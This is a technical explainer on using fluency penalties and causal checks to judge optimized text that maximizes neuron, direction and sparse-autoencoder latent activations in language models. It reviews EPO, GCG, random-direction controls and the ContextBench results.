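# Fluency constraints and causal checks as controls for optimized feature-activating text

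## What optimized feature-activating text is and how it can mislead

Optimized feature-activating text is text that a search procedure assembles to maximize a chosen quantity inside a language model. Researchers use it as evidence of what that quantity represents. If the texts that raise the quantity most are all about cooking, for example, it probably has something to do with cooking. This evidence can mislead because the search optimizes only for a high value, and it may reach one with text that has little to do with what the quantity tracks in ordinary writing.

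### Inside the model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token at each position. It does this through a stack of layers, each of which takes a list of numbers for every token position and passes on an altered list. These internal numbers are the model's activations.

A feature is a quantity inside the model that researchers think stands for something in the input. Its activation (in the singular) is the value it takes on a given text. The simplest candidate is a neuron, which is one number. A direction is a weighted sum of many numbers. Both often respond to several unrelated things, apparently because models pack in more features than they have dimensions to hold them, so much recent work uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead. This is a small extra network that learns to rewrite a list of activations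 $x$ as a few active entries from a large dictionary:

$$a = \sigma(W_{enc}x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,a + b_{dec}$$

Each entry of $a$ is a latent, and nearly all latents are zero on any one token. The encoder $W_{enc}$ reads each latent's value from the activations, and the decoder $W_{dec}$ writes back that latent's direction, scaled by the value. The direction the encoder reads for a latent need not match the direction the decoder writes.

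### Why search for text at all

To find out what a latent encodes, one can search for the text $t$ that maximizes its value $a_i(t)$, a method called activation maximization. *DORA* (2022), a paper on outlier representations in neural networks, traces the idea to work by Erhan and colleagues in 2009 and distinguishes natural maximizing inputs, taken from an existing corpus, from artificial ones, constructed by an optimizer. With images, the optimizer can start from noise and adjust every pixel slightly. Tokens are discrete, so text searches instead swap whole tokens and keep those that increase the activation. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) does this without regard for fluency, and Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO) extends GCG with a preference for fluent text.

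The usual alternative is to run the model over a corpus and collect the maximally activating dataset examples. This is more efficient for a survey of thousands of latents, as Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) acknowledge in *ADAPT*, because a single pass over the corpus serves all of them. But the examples can only show patterns that occur in the corpus. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected top examples for neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an earlier language model from Google. In a set of Quora questions, the top examples seemed to be about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages they were sentences that open with a date, and in novels they described people pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of things. Across four corpora, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron, each of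 which would have convinced someone who had looked at only one corpus.

Searching can also find triggers that are rare in ordinary text. In *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) studied a neuron in the open model Pythia-12B that reacts to phrases introducing an example. Their search found the misspelling "exmaple", which a corpus scan would find only after covering a great deal of text. It also found "i.e. for example", which activates the neuron more strongly than the ordinary phrases do and which their corpus scan did not find.

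Optimization can also help separate correlated features. If every text about some concept in a corpus is also in Portuguese, the corpus cannot show whether a latent tracks the concept or the language, but an optimizer can vary one without the other. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) made the same argument for image networks in *Feature Visualization*, writing that optimization separates what causes a neuron to fire from what only correlates with those causes.

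*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes an intermediate approach. Its AI agent inserts vocabulary tokens one by one into short templates, such as "The" plus the token, and records how strongly a latent activates. In some cases, the agent recovered activating tokens that were missing from the available corpus examples. This takes little compute for a single latent, but a template of one or two words will tend to miss a latent that needs a longer context.

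Olah and colleagues found early on that an unconstrained image search produced noise and fine repeating patterns that activated the network strongly but do not occur in photographs. They place the available methods on a spectrum from unconstrained search, which avoids misleading correlations but has little connection to real use, to dataset search, which has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Fluency is the obvious constraint for text, but any constraint that makes the results more realistic also moves them toward the dataset end and lets some of the misleading correlations back in.

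### Putting a number on fluency

A language model gives every token in a text a probability in light of the tokens before it. The negative natural logarithm of that probability is the token's surprise, in units called nats. A token the model was certain of scores 0, and a token with a probability of one in forty scores about 3.7. The cross-entropy of a text with $n$ tokens is the average surprise,

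$$H(t) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

and its perplexity is $e^{H}$. The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* reads perplexity as a weighted count of the options open at each step. In a toy language of three color words, all equally likely, the perplexity is 3. If the model expects "red" 80 percent of the time, the perplexity of "red red red red blue" drops to 1.89, although there are still three words to choose from.

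Thompson and colleagues measured 12-token slices of the Pile, a large public collection of training text, and found a mean cross-entropy of 3.7 nats (a perplexity of about 40) with a standard deviation of 1.1. They count anything under 6 nats (a perplexity of about 400), roughly two standard deviations above the mean, as within the normal range. A perplexity of 121 would be very poor for a long document, but it is only one standard deviation above the mean for 12 tokens because the model has so little context to predict from.

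A fluency penalty adds this quantity to the search objective, so the optimizer maximizes $a_i(t) - \lambda H(t)$ for some weight $\lambda$. $H(t)$ depends on both the text and the scoring model, so a different model will give a different figure, and *N-gram Language Models* adds that figures from two models are comparable only if the models share a vocabulary. Because $H(t)$ is an average, it can also hide a single very improbable token. If eleven tokens score 3 nats each and a twelfth scores 15, meaning the model gave it about one chance in three million, the mean is 4.0 nats. That is well inside the normal range for a 12-token slice, yet the improbable token may account for all of the feature's activation.

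### Ablation and activation patching

Fluency concerns the text alone. To learn what a text does inside the model, researchers intervene on the activations.

Ablation replaces an internal value with something neutral and measures how the output changes. The replacement can be zero (zero ablation) or the value's average over a dataset (mean ablation). In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider mean ablation slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for most internal values. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", the activations carry the facts that the text is English, that it states a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablating a component disturbs the output if the component matters for any of these facts, so the result doesn't show which one. Ablation also tends to push the model further from its normal working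 state than patching does.

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with a value from another run. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, describes the method in three runs. First, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the researcher saves the activations. Next, it completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Finally, the researcher runs the Colosseum prompt again but replaces the activation at one layer and position with the saved one. If the answer shifts toward "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the landmarks. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the direction of copying matters. Copying from a run that shows some behavior into a run that lacks it tests whether a component is sufficient for the behavior, and copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. A component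 can pass one test and fail the other. For example, if either of two components can produce the behavior, disabling only one changes nothing, so neither looks necessary. The results of both tests hold only for the kinds of prompt compared.

### Three texts with the same activation

A made-up example with three numbers shows how a high activation can mislead. Suppose a model has the values $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ at some layer, and the feature under study is their sum. Everything later in the model uses only $x_1+x_3$. In natural text, $x_1$ varies while $x_2$ and $x_3$ stay at zero.

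| Text | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Feature | Effect on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Optimized text that raises $x_2$ | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Optimized text that raises $x_3$ | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a toy network in which one hidden unit carries the signal. A second unit, $x_2$, is a disconnected direction, which means that nothing later in the model reads it. A third, $x_3$, stays at zero on all the data, although changing it would change the output. The paper calls this a dormant direction, meaning one that could change the output but hardly varies on the inputs studied.

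On natural text the feature and its effect always agree, so a researcher with only a corpus would take the feature for a faithful reading of $x_1$ and find no counterexample. Nothing in the optimizer's objective preserves this agreement. Raising any of the three numbers by one unit raises the feature by exactly one unit, so the search tends to increase whichever number the available tokens can push furthest. If that is $x_2$, the search may well reach a feature value of 9 where the best natural text reached 6, and the record activation would then indicate a problem rather than success. Real cases are presumably mixtures. For example, a text with all three numbers at 2 also gives a feature value of 6, with an effect of 4.

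Now suppose a researcher copies all three numbers from each text's run into a run where they are zero. The output rises by 6 for the natural text, by 0 for the text that raises $x_2$, and by 6 for the text that raises $x_3$. This patching shows that $x_2$ is disconnected from the output, but it doesn't distinguish the text that raises the dormant $x_3$ from the natural text. To see that $x_3$ is outside its normal range, the researcher would have to compare each number with the range it covers on natural text.

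Ablation can be even more misleading. Suppose the feature is an SAE latent whose encoder reads all three numbers but whose decoder writes only to $x_1$. Training on natural text could easily produce such a latent, since $x_1$ is the only number that needs reconstructing there. Ablating the latent subtracts the decoder's output, which is 6 units of $x_1$. On the natural text, $x_1$ falls from 6 to 0 and the output falls by 6. On the text that raises $x_2$, $x_1$ falls from 0 to −6 and the output again falls by 6. The two results match even though raising $x_2$ had no effect on the output, because the ablation measures the effect of changing $x_1$ along the decoder's direction, not the effect of the text.

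A fluency penalty does not directly change any of the three numbers. It helps to the extent that fluent text does not affect $x_2$ and $x_3$, which has to be tested for each model.

### Upstream and downstream

Asking whether an optimized text works through the "same pathway" as natural text combines two questions that can have different answers. The upstream question is which earlier parts of the model respond to the text and by what route they raise the feature. The downstream question is how the raised feature affects later layers and the output. In the example, the text that raises $x_3$ differs from natural text upstream but matches it downstream, at least as far as we can tell from the output.

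Text that activates a feature through an unfamiliar upstream route may still be a legitimate trigger. Thompson and colleagues point out that different circuitry may activate the same feature, and they would like searches to look for this variety deliberately. They also suspect that one of their odder results, a text ending in "example f.ie.", works by activating the circuitry for "example" and "i.e." together. If so, the text is a strange combination of ordinary triggers.

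It is hard to predict a feature's downstream effect because the text that activates it often differs from the text it promotes. A feature that detects hair, for example, may not make the model write about hair. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave SAE latents from Google's Gemma 2 models an input score and an output score. The input score is the share of a latent's top activating tokens that also appear among the tokens its decoder direction points to. The output score measures how much amplifying the latent makes the model predict those same tokens. Latents rarely scored high on both. A latent in layer 8 that fires on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005, and strongly amplifying it made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 that promotes "hair" had an input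 score of 0 and an output score of 0.81.

Liu and colleagues found much the same when they compared written descriptions of what activates a latent and what it promotes. The two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7 percent of the 215 latents for which both were well supported. Most of the differing descriptions were still related. For example, one latent responds to tourism and promotes particular destinations such as Malibu and Puglia. A few were unrelated, as with the latent that responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst". A language model helped sort the pairs into these classes, so the exact share is somewhat uncertain, but the gap is too wide to be a sorting error.

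A small or puzzling effect on the output therefore does not show that an optimized text is misleading. The latent for "primary" would fail any test that required a large effect on its own tokens, even on natural text. A fair test compares the optimized text with natural text that activates the same feature to a similar level.

Strange text is not necessarily misleading, either. Few people write "Exmaple" on purpose, but a neuron that detects the introduction of examples should fire on it, because a reader would understand it as introducing an example. What counts as natural also depends on the corpus. In the three-number example, $x_3$ is dormant only on the texts someone scanned. If the corpus was all English and $x_3$ carries the same concept in French, the optimized text that raises $x_3$ is a discovery about the feature, but it is an exploit if no text that anyone would write moves $x_3$.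 The activation and the effect on the output are 6 in both cases, so these measurements cannot distinguish them.

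## A fluency penalty applied to neurons in Pythia-12B

Thompson and colleagues introduced EPO in early 2024 and tested it on Pythia-12B. Neighboring fields already used fluency terms. *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning* (2022), for instance, added one to a search for prompts that help a model classify text, weighting the task and fluency separately. The resulting prompts worked about as well as those found without it and had much lower perplexity. Thompson and colleagues applied the idea to neurons and other internal quantities. They also ran the search on random directions, and that control is more informative about the penalty than the neuron results are.

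### How the search swaps tokens

Because tokens are discrete, a search cannot adjust them gradually as it would pixels. In *What does BERT dream of?*, Bäuerle and Wexler tried to avoid this problem by feeding BERT a weighted blend of tokens and slowly forcing the blend to settle on one. They started each search from one of the ten corpus sentences that activated the neuron most, but still could not consistently recover the starting activation. In one run, "hands", the word that would have activated the neuron most, lost almost all its weight and never regained it. Another neuron responded strongly to "for" but hardly at all to the tokens the model represents most similarly, so a gradual search had no steady rise in activation to follow toward "for".

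GCG swaps whole tokens instead. Its central step goes back to earlier work on prompts, including Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*. A model starts by looking up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. This lookup is equivalent to multiplying a table of embeddings by a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. Multiplication has a derivative, so one backward pass through the model gives an estimate for every possible swap at every position. If $e_w$ is the embedding of token $w$ and $g_j$ is the gradient of the score $L$ with respect to the embedding at position $j$, then replacing the current token $t_j$ with $w$ should change the score by roughly

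$$\Delta_j(w) \approx (e_w - e_{t_j}) \cdot g_j$$

The estimate is reliable only for very small changes, and replacing a word changes more than that. The search therefore uses the estimate only to draw up a shortlist, then runs the model on the shortlisted texts and keeps the best. It needs a shortlist because, with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a 12-token text has about 600,000 single-token variants.

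Cardoso and colleagues tested the shortlist on SAE latents from Gemma 2 2B. Swaps that raised the activation came almost evenly from all parts of the shortlist, although the top ranks contributed a disproportionate share of the total gain. When they drew candidates from the model's predictions instead, they found many helpful swaps that the gradient had ranked low, mostly punctuation and formatting tokens. A search that fails to activate a feature is therefore weak evidence that no text would activate it.

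This step does not favor readable text. The best prompt that Shin and colleagues found for judging film reviews with the model RoBERTa was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", placed after the review. It helped the model reach 91 percent accuracy.

### The objective and the loop

EPO's objective is the feature's activation $f(t)$ minus the fluency penalty:

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \lambda H(t)$$

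The weight $\lambda$ sets how much activation the search can trade for making the text one nat more predictable on average. Thompson and colleagues used Pythia-12B to compute both the activation and the fluency penalty. A different model can score fluency if it splits text into the same tokens. They found that the texts were easier for people to understand when the scoring model was larger.

The search keeps eight texts of 12 tokens each, all random at the start, and eight values of $\lambda$ spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10. Each round has four steps.

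1. A backward pass for each text gives the gradient of the whole objective, penalty included, for every vocabulary token at every position.
2. At each position, the search shortlists the 512 tokens with the most promising gradients.
3. It makes 32 variants of each text, each with one token replaced by a random choice from the shortlist. This gives 256 candidates.
4. The model runs on all 256, and for each of the eight weights the search keeps the candidate with the highest $L_\lambda$. One candidate may win at several weights.

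A run lasts 300 rounds and takes about 200 seconds on one RTX A6000 graphics card. With one text and $\lambda = 0$, the procedure reduces to GCG.

Searches of this kind often get stuck. A two-token word is a typical obstacle, because replacing either token alone produces nonsense that the search would have to pass through to reach a better word. EPO therefore restarts every 30 rounds. It draws a weight at random between 0.667 and 6, keeps the text that scores best at that weight and discards the other seven. The results are much worse at first, but within about ten rounds they are usually better than before the restart at every level of fluency.

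### Why eight weights

Two texts that the search found for one neuron show the effect of the weight $\lambda$. The first activates the neuron at 7.34 and has a cross-entropy of 3.48 nats, while the second activates it at 10.13 and has a cross-entropy of 7.68 nats. The second text's activation is 2.79 higher and its cross-entropy is 4.20 nats higher, so it scores higher overall whenever $\lambda$ is below $2.79/4.20$, or about 0.66. Of these two texts, the search would select the second, less fluent one at the three smallest of the eight weights (0.10, 0.19 and 0.37) and the first at the other five.

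That threshold depends on the neuron. Activations have no common scale, so a weight that has little effect for one neuron can outweigh the activation of another. The amount of activation lost by requiring fluency also varies. For the first neuron in layer 2, the best text under 6 nats reached an activation of 3.93, which is 59 percent of the 6.71 reached without a limit. For a neuron in layer 22, the corresponding figure was 89 percent. A researcher could hardly guess this in advance, and a single badly chosen weight would produce either gibberish or fluent text that leaves the neuron inactive. With a range of weights, one run finds the Pareto frontier, the set of texts that no other text found beats on both activation and fluency. The researcher can then choose from that set.

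The frontier is clearest in a test where Thompson and colleagues searched for texts that make the model predict the word "dog" next. They scored each text by the lead of "dog" over the closest alternative in the model's raw output scores, and they banned "dog" from the texts because the search otherwise tended to repeat it. A text ending "those that can quickly startle your" gave "dog" a lead of 0.97 at a perplexity of 91. A clumsier one that began with "canine" gave a lead of 3.24 at a perplexity of 208. The largest lead, 4.62, came from a string of fragments with a perplexity of almost 19,000. Text that was awkward but not absurd thus reached about 70 percent of the largest lead. Cardoso and colleagues later found no clear gain in interpretability from the more fluent texts on a frontier.

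### Where to draw the line

The weights determine what the search looks for, but a separate cutoff determines which results are fluent enough to count. Thompson and colleagues use their limit of 6 nats, which is about two standard deviations above the mean for 12-token sequences from the Pile (the mean is 3.7 nats and the standard deviation is 1.1).

This limit is loose. A text at 6 nats is 2.3 nats per token more surprising than the average slice, or 27.6 nats over 12 tokens, which makes the whole text about a trillion times less probable. Natural slices also vary this much, since 12 tokens cut from the middle of a price list or a citation are hard to predict too. The limit is best read as a test of whether a text is about as predictable as something in the Pile, and a text can pass it without looking like a sentence.

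A low score doesn't guarantee good text either. *ContextBench* (2025), which develops later variants of EPO, warns that very low cross-entropy can indicate repetition. Among the generated passages examined in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), one made up of repetitions had one of the lowest perplexities, while a well-formed sentence that used "carrot" in an unusual way had the highest.

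### The "example" neuron

The neuron that reacts to phrases introducing an example is L10.N5, neuron 5 in layer 10. Thompson and colleagues ran the search on it 60 times from different random starts and compared the results with the 64 texts that activated it most among 500 million tokens of the Pile. Here are some of the texts the search found, with the paper's category for each.

| Category | Text | Cross-entropy | Activation |
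|---|---|---|---|
| Basic phrase | Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example | 3.48 | 7.34 |
| Adversarial | priced in relation to the previous price (ie example, if | 3.81 | 6.71 |
| Misspelling | company-phone-number,email-address Exsample | 3.89 | 5.04 |
| Misspelling | Select Correspond with Source (For exampl, | 6.85 | 8.06 |
| Highest activation | Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example | 7.68 | 10.13 |
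| Basic phrase | active serum \*H or Enlishley reported alterations (\* ejemplo | 9.66 | 7.64 |

The neuron responds to English phrases, misspellings such as "exmaple", and the Spanish "ejemplo". Thompson and colleagues class stacked phrases such as "ie for example" as adversarial because they seem to raise the activation by combining several triggers. At a cross-entropy of 4 nats, the search found activations 1 to 1.5 higher than any in the corpus sample. This is the paper's best evidence that a search can exceed the activations found in the corpus and still produce fluent text.

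The 6-nat limit sorts these texts rather badly. The adversarial text scores almost exactly the average for natural text, so it passes easily. The limit would discard the text with "ejemplo", although a researcher would want to know that the neuron responds to a Spanish word. That text fails because the words around "ejemplo" are garbled, and a longer search might have found a fluent Spanish sentence.

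Two of the texts end in the same phrase, "so for example", but one reaches an activation of 7.34 and the other 10.13. The difference of 2.8 must come from the tokens before the phrase. Several of the other strong texts also mention prices, percentages or frequencies, a pattern the paper does not discuss. The neuron may respond more strongly to examples in numerical contexts, or the search may have found tokens that raise the activation for some unrelated reason. One could test this by putting the phrase after ordinary sentences about percentages and measuring how much of the 2.8 difference is reproduced.

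Nearly every text that activates the neuron above 5 contains a phrase for introducing an example, but many unrelated texts reach values up to 5. A heavy fluency penalty lowers the activation and can push the search into the range where the neuron also responds to unrelated texts. Variation between runs makes this problem worse. The highest activation in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, and the highest among texts below 5 nats ranged from 0 to 8.6. A researcher who ran the search once could easily have ended up with a fluent text that had nothing to do with examples.

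L3.N1000, a neuron in layer 3, was much harder to interpret. Its strongest texts contained words for components, such as "nodal", "modules" and "subsystem", but also list markers such as "1:" and "2:", and the word "depending". Even the texts with the highest activations had mixed meanings. The search again found text with a higher activation than the best corpus example, which reached 4.6, but Thompson and colleagues concede that it gave them only a little evidence about what the neuron does. Finding fairly fluent text with a high activation doesn't help to interpret a feature that has no single meaning.

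### Random directions as a control

A neuron is at least a component of the model, so there is some reason to expect it to do something. A direction drawn at random has no such claim. To see what the search would do with one, Thompson and colleagues turned to the residual stream, the running list of numbers for each token that every layer reads and adds to. In Pythia-12B it has 5,120 entries. They drew 50 random vectors at each of seven layers, from layer 4 to layer 28, and looked for texts that would push the residual stream as far as possible along each vector $v$. The score was

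$$a(t) = \left(\frac{x(t) - \mu}{\sigma}\right) \cdot v$$

where $x(t)$ is the residual stream, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ put its entries on a common scale.

They looked for high-scoring texts by trying 1,024 strings of random tokens, by scanning 100 million tokens of the Pile, and by running EPO. Some vectors are easier to align with than others, so they expressed each score as the number of standard deviations above the random strings' mean score for that vector.

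With no limit on cross-entropy, EPO reached the highest scores, well above those of the corpus texts. When only search results below 6 nats were kept, the corpus texts scored slightly higher, and the two distributions were broadly similar. This comparison favors the corpus a little, because the limit applied only to the search results, on the reasoning that natural text is natural by definition. Some of the winning corpus texts may well have been above 6 nats.

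For L10.N5, by contrast, the search beat the corpus at equal fluency. The most likely explanation for the difference is the number of attempts. The neuron result pools 60 runs, while the random vectors seem to have had one each, and single runs on the neuron often did badly under a fluency limit. The corpus samples also differed in size. These results therefore don't establish that fluent text can push real neurons, but not random directions, beyond the natural range. Testing that would require equal numbers of runs and the same corpus for both. The paper's claim that its search consistently beats corpus examples also needs qualifying, because for random directions it holds only without the fluency limit.

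The control supports the limit in one respect. Much of the extra activation that an unrestricted search finds comes from text unlike anything in the corpus, and the limit brings scores back to roughly the level of natural text. This removes the most obvious sign of exploitation, an activation far above that of any natural text. But a text can still reach a normal activation through an abnormal source. In the three-number example, a text that raised the feature to 6 through the disconnected number matched the natural value exactly. Thompson and colleagues measured activation and fluency here but did not compare how the model processed the two kinds of text.

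In the control, the search also found fluent text that strongly activated random directions. Finding such text for a direction therefore doesn't show that the direction stands for something.

It doesn't help much if the texts also seem to share a theme. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences, telling them which corpus the sentences came from but not whether they were top-scoring or randomly selected. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets that most activated a BERT neuron and in 82 percent of those that scored highest along a random direction. For randomly selected sentences, the figure was 14 percent. The samples were small (25 sets for neurons and 33 for random directions), but the similarity is hard to dismiss. Part of the explanation is that BERT places similar sentences near one another. The sentences furthest out in any direction tend to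 be close together, so they have something in common whether or not the direction means anything.

Researchers studying image networks had already argued over this. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that the images that most activated a random direction were as similar to one another as those that most activated a single unit. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) measured how closely the active regions of an image overlapped with labeled concepts, and found that single units matched most concepts better than random combinations of units did. The two results are compatible because a direction's top examples can resemble one another even if the direction doesn't track any concept accurately across the rest of the data. To tell a feature from a random direction, a researcher therefore needs to check which inputs don't activate it as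 well as which activate it most.

SAE latents have the same problem. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with one part held at or near its random starting values. These scored 0.87 on an automated test of interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. The similar scores are weaker evidence against SAEs than they seem, because the rest of each autoencoder still learned from data, and in one version the directions could move some way from their starting points. Even so, a good score on such a test does not show that training found the right directions. Anyone who uses optimized text to argue that a latent is meaningful should run the same search on random directions and report both results.

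### What an average hides

Apart from these questions about the feature, the 6-nat limit leaves a lot of room for a single very improbable token to hide in the mean. If eleven tokens have the Pile's average surprise of 3.7 nats and a twelfth has 15, the mean is

$$\frac{11 \times 3.7 + 15}{12} = \frac{55.7}{12} \approx 4.6$$

This is less than one standard deviation above the average for natural text. A second token at 15 nats would raise the mean to 5.6, still under the limit. If only one token were strange, its surprise could rise to 31 nats, a probability of about one in 40 trillion, before the mean reached 6. In practice, a text can pass with almost any single token in it, provided the rest is ordinary.

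The search can benefit from using this room. Replacing a 3.7-nat token with a 15-nat one raises the mean by 11.3/12, or 0.94 nats. At a weight of 0.37, an activation gain of about 0.35 offsets that increase, which is small for a neuron that can reach 10. In a text of 100 tokens, a gain of about 0.04 is enough. An odd token usually also makes the tokens after it harder to predict, which adds to the penalty unless the odd token comes last. Early-layer neurons such as L3.N1000 depend mostly on the last few tokens, so a strange token at the end adds least to the penalty and can raise the activation most.

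One remedy is to penalize high surprise more than proportionally. In *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis*, Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2021) predicted whether people find a sentence acceptable by raising each word's surprise to a power $k$ and adding up the results. On two collections of human judgments, a power of 1.25 or 1.5 predicted acceptability better than the plain sum, so people seem to mind uneven surprise. Using only the most surprising word did much worse, presumably because it ignores the rest of the sentence.

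The correction is modest, though. With $k = 1.5$, the text with one strange token scores about 14 percent worse than a text with the same mean spread evenly over its tokens. With $k = 2$, it scores about 45 percent worse, but on one of the two collections that power predicted the judgments less well than the plain sum. Nobody had optimized these sentences against the measure, either, and a search could exploit weaknesses in a new formula. It seems safer to keep the mean and report the highest single-token surprise next to it.

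It also matters which token causes the activation. For several of their texts, Thompson and colleagues tried 32 replacements at each position and recorded how far the activation fell. The layer 2 neuron depended mostly on tokens near the end, while neurons in layers 12 and 17 also depended on earlier words. They did not compare these results with how surprising each token was, though this would be easy to do. If replacing the 15-nat token removes nearly all the activation and replacing any of the other eleven changes little, the text is evidence about that one token, however fluent the rest is.

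## ContextBench and fluent text for sparse autoencoder latents

Thompson and colleagues thought that running their search on SAE latents would be a valuable next step, but they did not do it. Shabalin and colleagues (2024) did so in *Evolutionary Prompt Optimization for SAE Feature Visualization*. *ContextBench*, a benchmark by Graham and colleagues, then compared EPO with other methods on a larger set of latents and counted only texts within fixed fluency limits.

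### EPO on latents in GPT-2 and Gemma

Shabalin and colleagues began with the original EPO code and an arbitrarily chosen latent in the small model GPT-2. The latent seemed to respond to text about legalizing things. The first run found a mostly readable text that activated it more than any corpus example. That corpus had only 3 million tokens, compared with 500 million for the "example" neuron, so its highest activation was easier to exceed.

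For Gemma 1 2B, they rewrote the search. The new version chooses replacement tokens to which the model assigns high probability given the preceding text, and a fifth of the time it doesn't use the gradient shortlist. It can also change several tokens in one step or swap two positions, which lets it get past the two-token words that block single-token replacements. It uses eight fluency weights from 1 to 20 and takes about five minutes per latent.

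The resulting texts mostly resembled the corpus examples. One exception was a latent that the researchers had labeled "something is prohibited" after reading its corpus examples. The search produced texts about meetings, and they concluded that their label was wrong. It may have been, but the search maximized the match between the residual stream and the latent's decoder direction, not the latent's own value. A latent's decoder direction can differ from its encoder direction, so a text could score well while the latent stayed nearly inactive.

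Something similar may have happened with a latent for repeated tokens. One of its strongest texts contained "shenan", the start of "shenanigans", which appeared only once. Shabalin and colleagues suspected that the search selected this token for its direct effect on the model's output scores rather than for activating the latent. Running both sets of texts through the encoder would show whether the latents were active.

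At the start of a text, Gemma gave most of its probability to fragments such as "increa", "secon" and "maneu", which any reader would take for typing errors. Because the fluency penalty was based on cross-entropy, it favored these fragments, and they dominated the first position. The researchers eliminated them by putting the standard opening of a chat message before each text.

For another latent, one for warnings about explicit material, only the last few tokens mattered. In a case like this, a heavier penalty mostly makes the earlier tokens more fluent, and Shabalin and colleagues found that those tokens did little to explain the latent.

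They also tried to activate two unrelated latents, one for legalization and one for Wonder Woman, on the same token. This worked only when they reduced the fluency weight to almost nothing. Their own handwritten attempt, which ended in "Wonder-weed", activated one latent on "Wonder-" and the other on "weed". There may be no ordinary sentence that activates both on the same token, in which case a search can find only strange ones.

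### A hundred latents and a fluency band

Graham and colleagues chose their latents by hand to vary in three respects:

- **Density** is the share of tokens on which a latent is active. They left out latents active on more than 2 percent of tokens or on fewer than 0.001 percent.
- **Vocabulary diversity** runs from latents that respond to a single word to latents that respond to many related concepts.
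- **Locality** separates latents that spike on one token, such as a question mark, from latents that stay active over a whole passage, such as one for French text.

With three levels of each, there are 27 combinations, each with at least two latents. The researchers also looked for latents they found interesting, so the set is not a random sample. The 2025 version has 102 latents, all from layer 15 or later in Gemma 2 2B. The revision, published as *ContextBench* at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, has 205. The activation figures below are for the 2025 version.

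Graham and colleagues ran EPO three times on each latent, starting from a different snippet of web text each time, with 36 tokens, eight fluency weights and 150 rounds. A method's score on a latent is the highest activation on any token in any of the method's texts, counting only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9 nats. They divided every score by the highest activation among the latent's corpus examples, so a score of 2 means twice that activation.

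One baseline was GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. It received each latent's top corpus examples and a short description from Neuronpedia, a public database of latents, and wrote new texts to match.

### Two ways to restore fluency

*ContextBench* introduces two variants of EPO that bring in a second model to repair the text during the search.

Every 50 rounds, EPO-Assist gives GPT-4o the current texts ranked by activation, but not the latent's description or its corpus examples. GPT-4o writes new texts. Some are grammatical paraphrases of the strongest texts, and others are based on different guesses about what those texts have in common. The new texts are cut or padded to the right length and then replace some of the population.

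The paraphrases could also serve as a check on the original texts. If a garbled text and its grammatical paraphrase activate a latent about equally, the latent probably responds to something they share, such as their meaning. If the activation is much lower for the paraphrase, it depended on the exact tokens. A researcher would only have to record both activations whenever GPT-4o paraphrases a text.

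EPO-Inpainting uses LLaDA, a diffusion language model that fills gaps using the text on both sides. Every 15 rounds, the search freezes the quarter of the tokens on which the latent is most active. It also freezes each remaining token with a probability of 25 percent, and LLaDA refills the rest. In a 36-token text, the search freezes 9 tokens for their activation and about 7 by chance, and LLaDA rewrites about 20.

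This lowers the average surprise without necessarily touching the part of the text that matters. Suppose the 9 most activating tokens have an average surprise of 12 nats and the other 27 have 8. The text's cross-entropy is then 9 nats. If LLaDA gradually brings the 27 down to 3 nats each, the cross-entropy falls to

$$\frac{9 \times 12 + 27 \times 3}{36} = 5.25$$

The text would now pass even the 6-nat limit, with its 9 strange tokens still in place. A better context would probably make some of them less surprising too, but the method doesn't require this.

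A second difficulty is that the token on which a latent is most active is not always the token that causes the activation. A latent for a person's surname might peak on the surname because of a first name three tokens earlier. Inpainting would protect the surname but could overwrite the first name. This matters less for highly local latents, where the two are usually the same token.

### What the win rates measure

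Within the band, the EPO methods beat every baseline on nearly all latents.

| Method | Latents with a text in the band | Median activation (corpus record = 1) | EPO beats it on | EPO-Inpainting beats it on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | 101 | 2.40 | – | 59.8% |
| EPO-Assist | 101 | 2.81 | 38.2% | 55.9% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 101 | 2.72 | 37.3% | – |
| GCG | 80 | 1.44 | 93.1% | 93.1% |
| GPT-4o | 75 | 0.77 | 97.1% | 98.0% |
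| Corpus examples | 99 | 1.00 | 95.1% | 96.1% |

EPO won on 95 latents and GCG on 6, but at least 21 of EPO's wins were by default, because GCG produced text in the band for only 80 latents, about four-fifths of the total. On the latents where both methods had a text, EPO won about 74 to 6, or 92.5 percent, so the defaults barely affect its win rate. The revision gives 92.4 percent.

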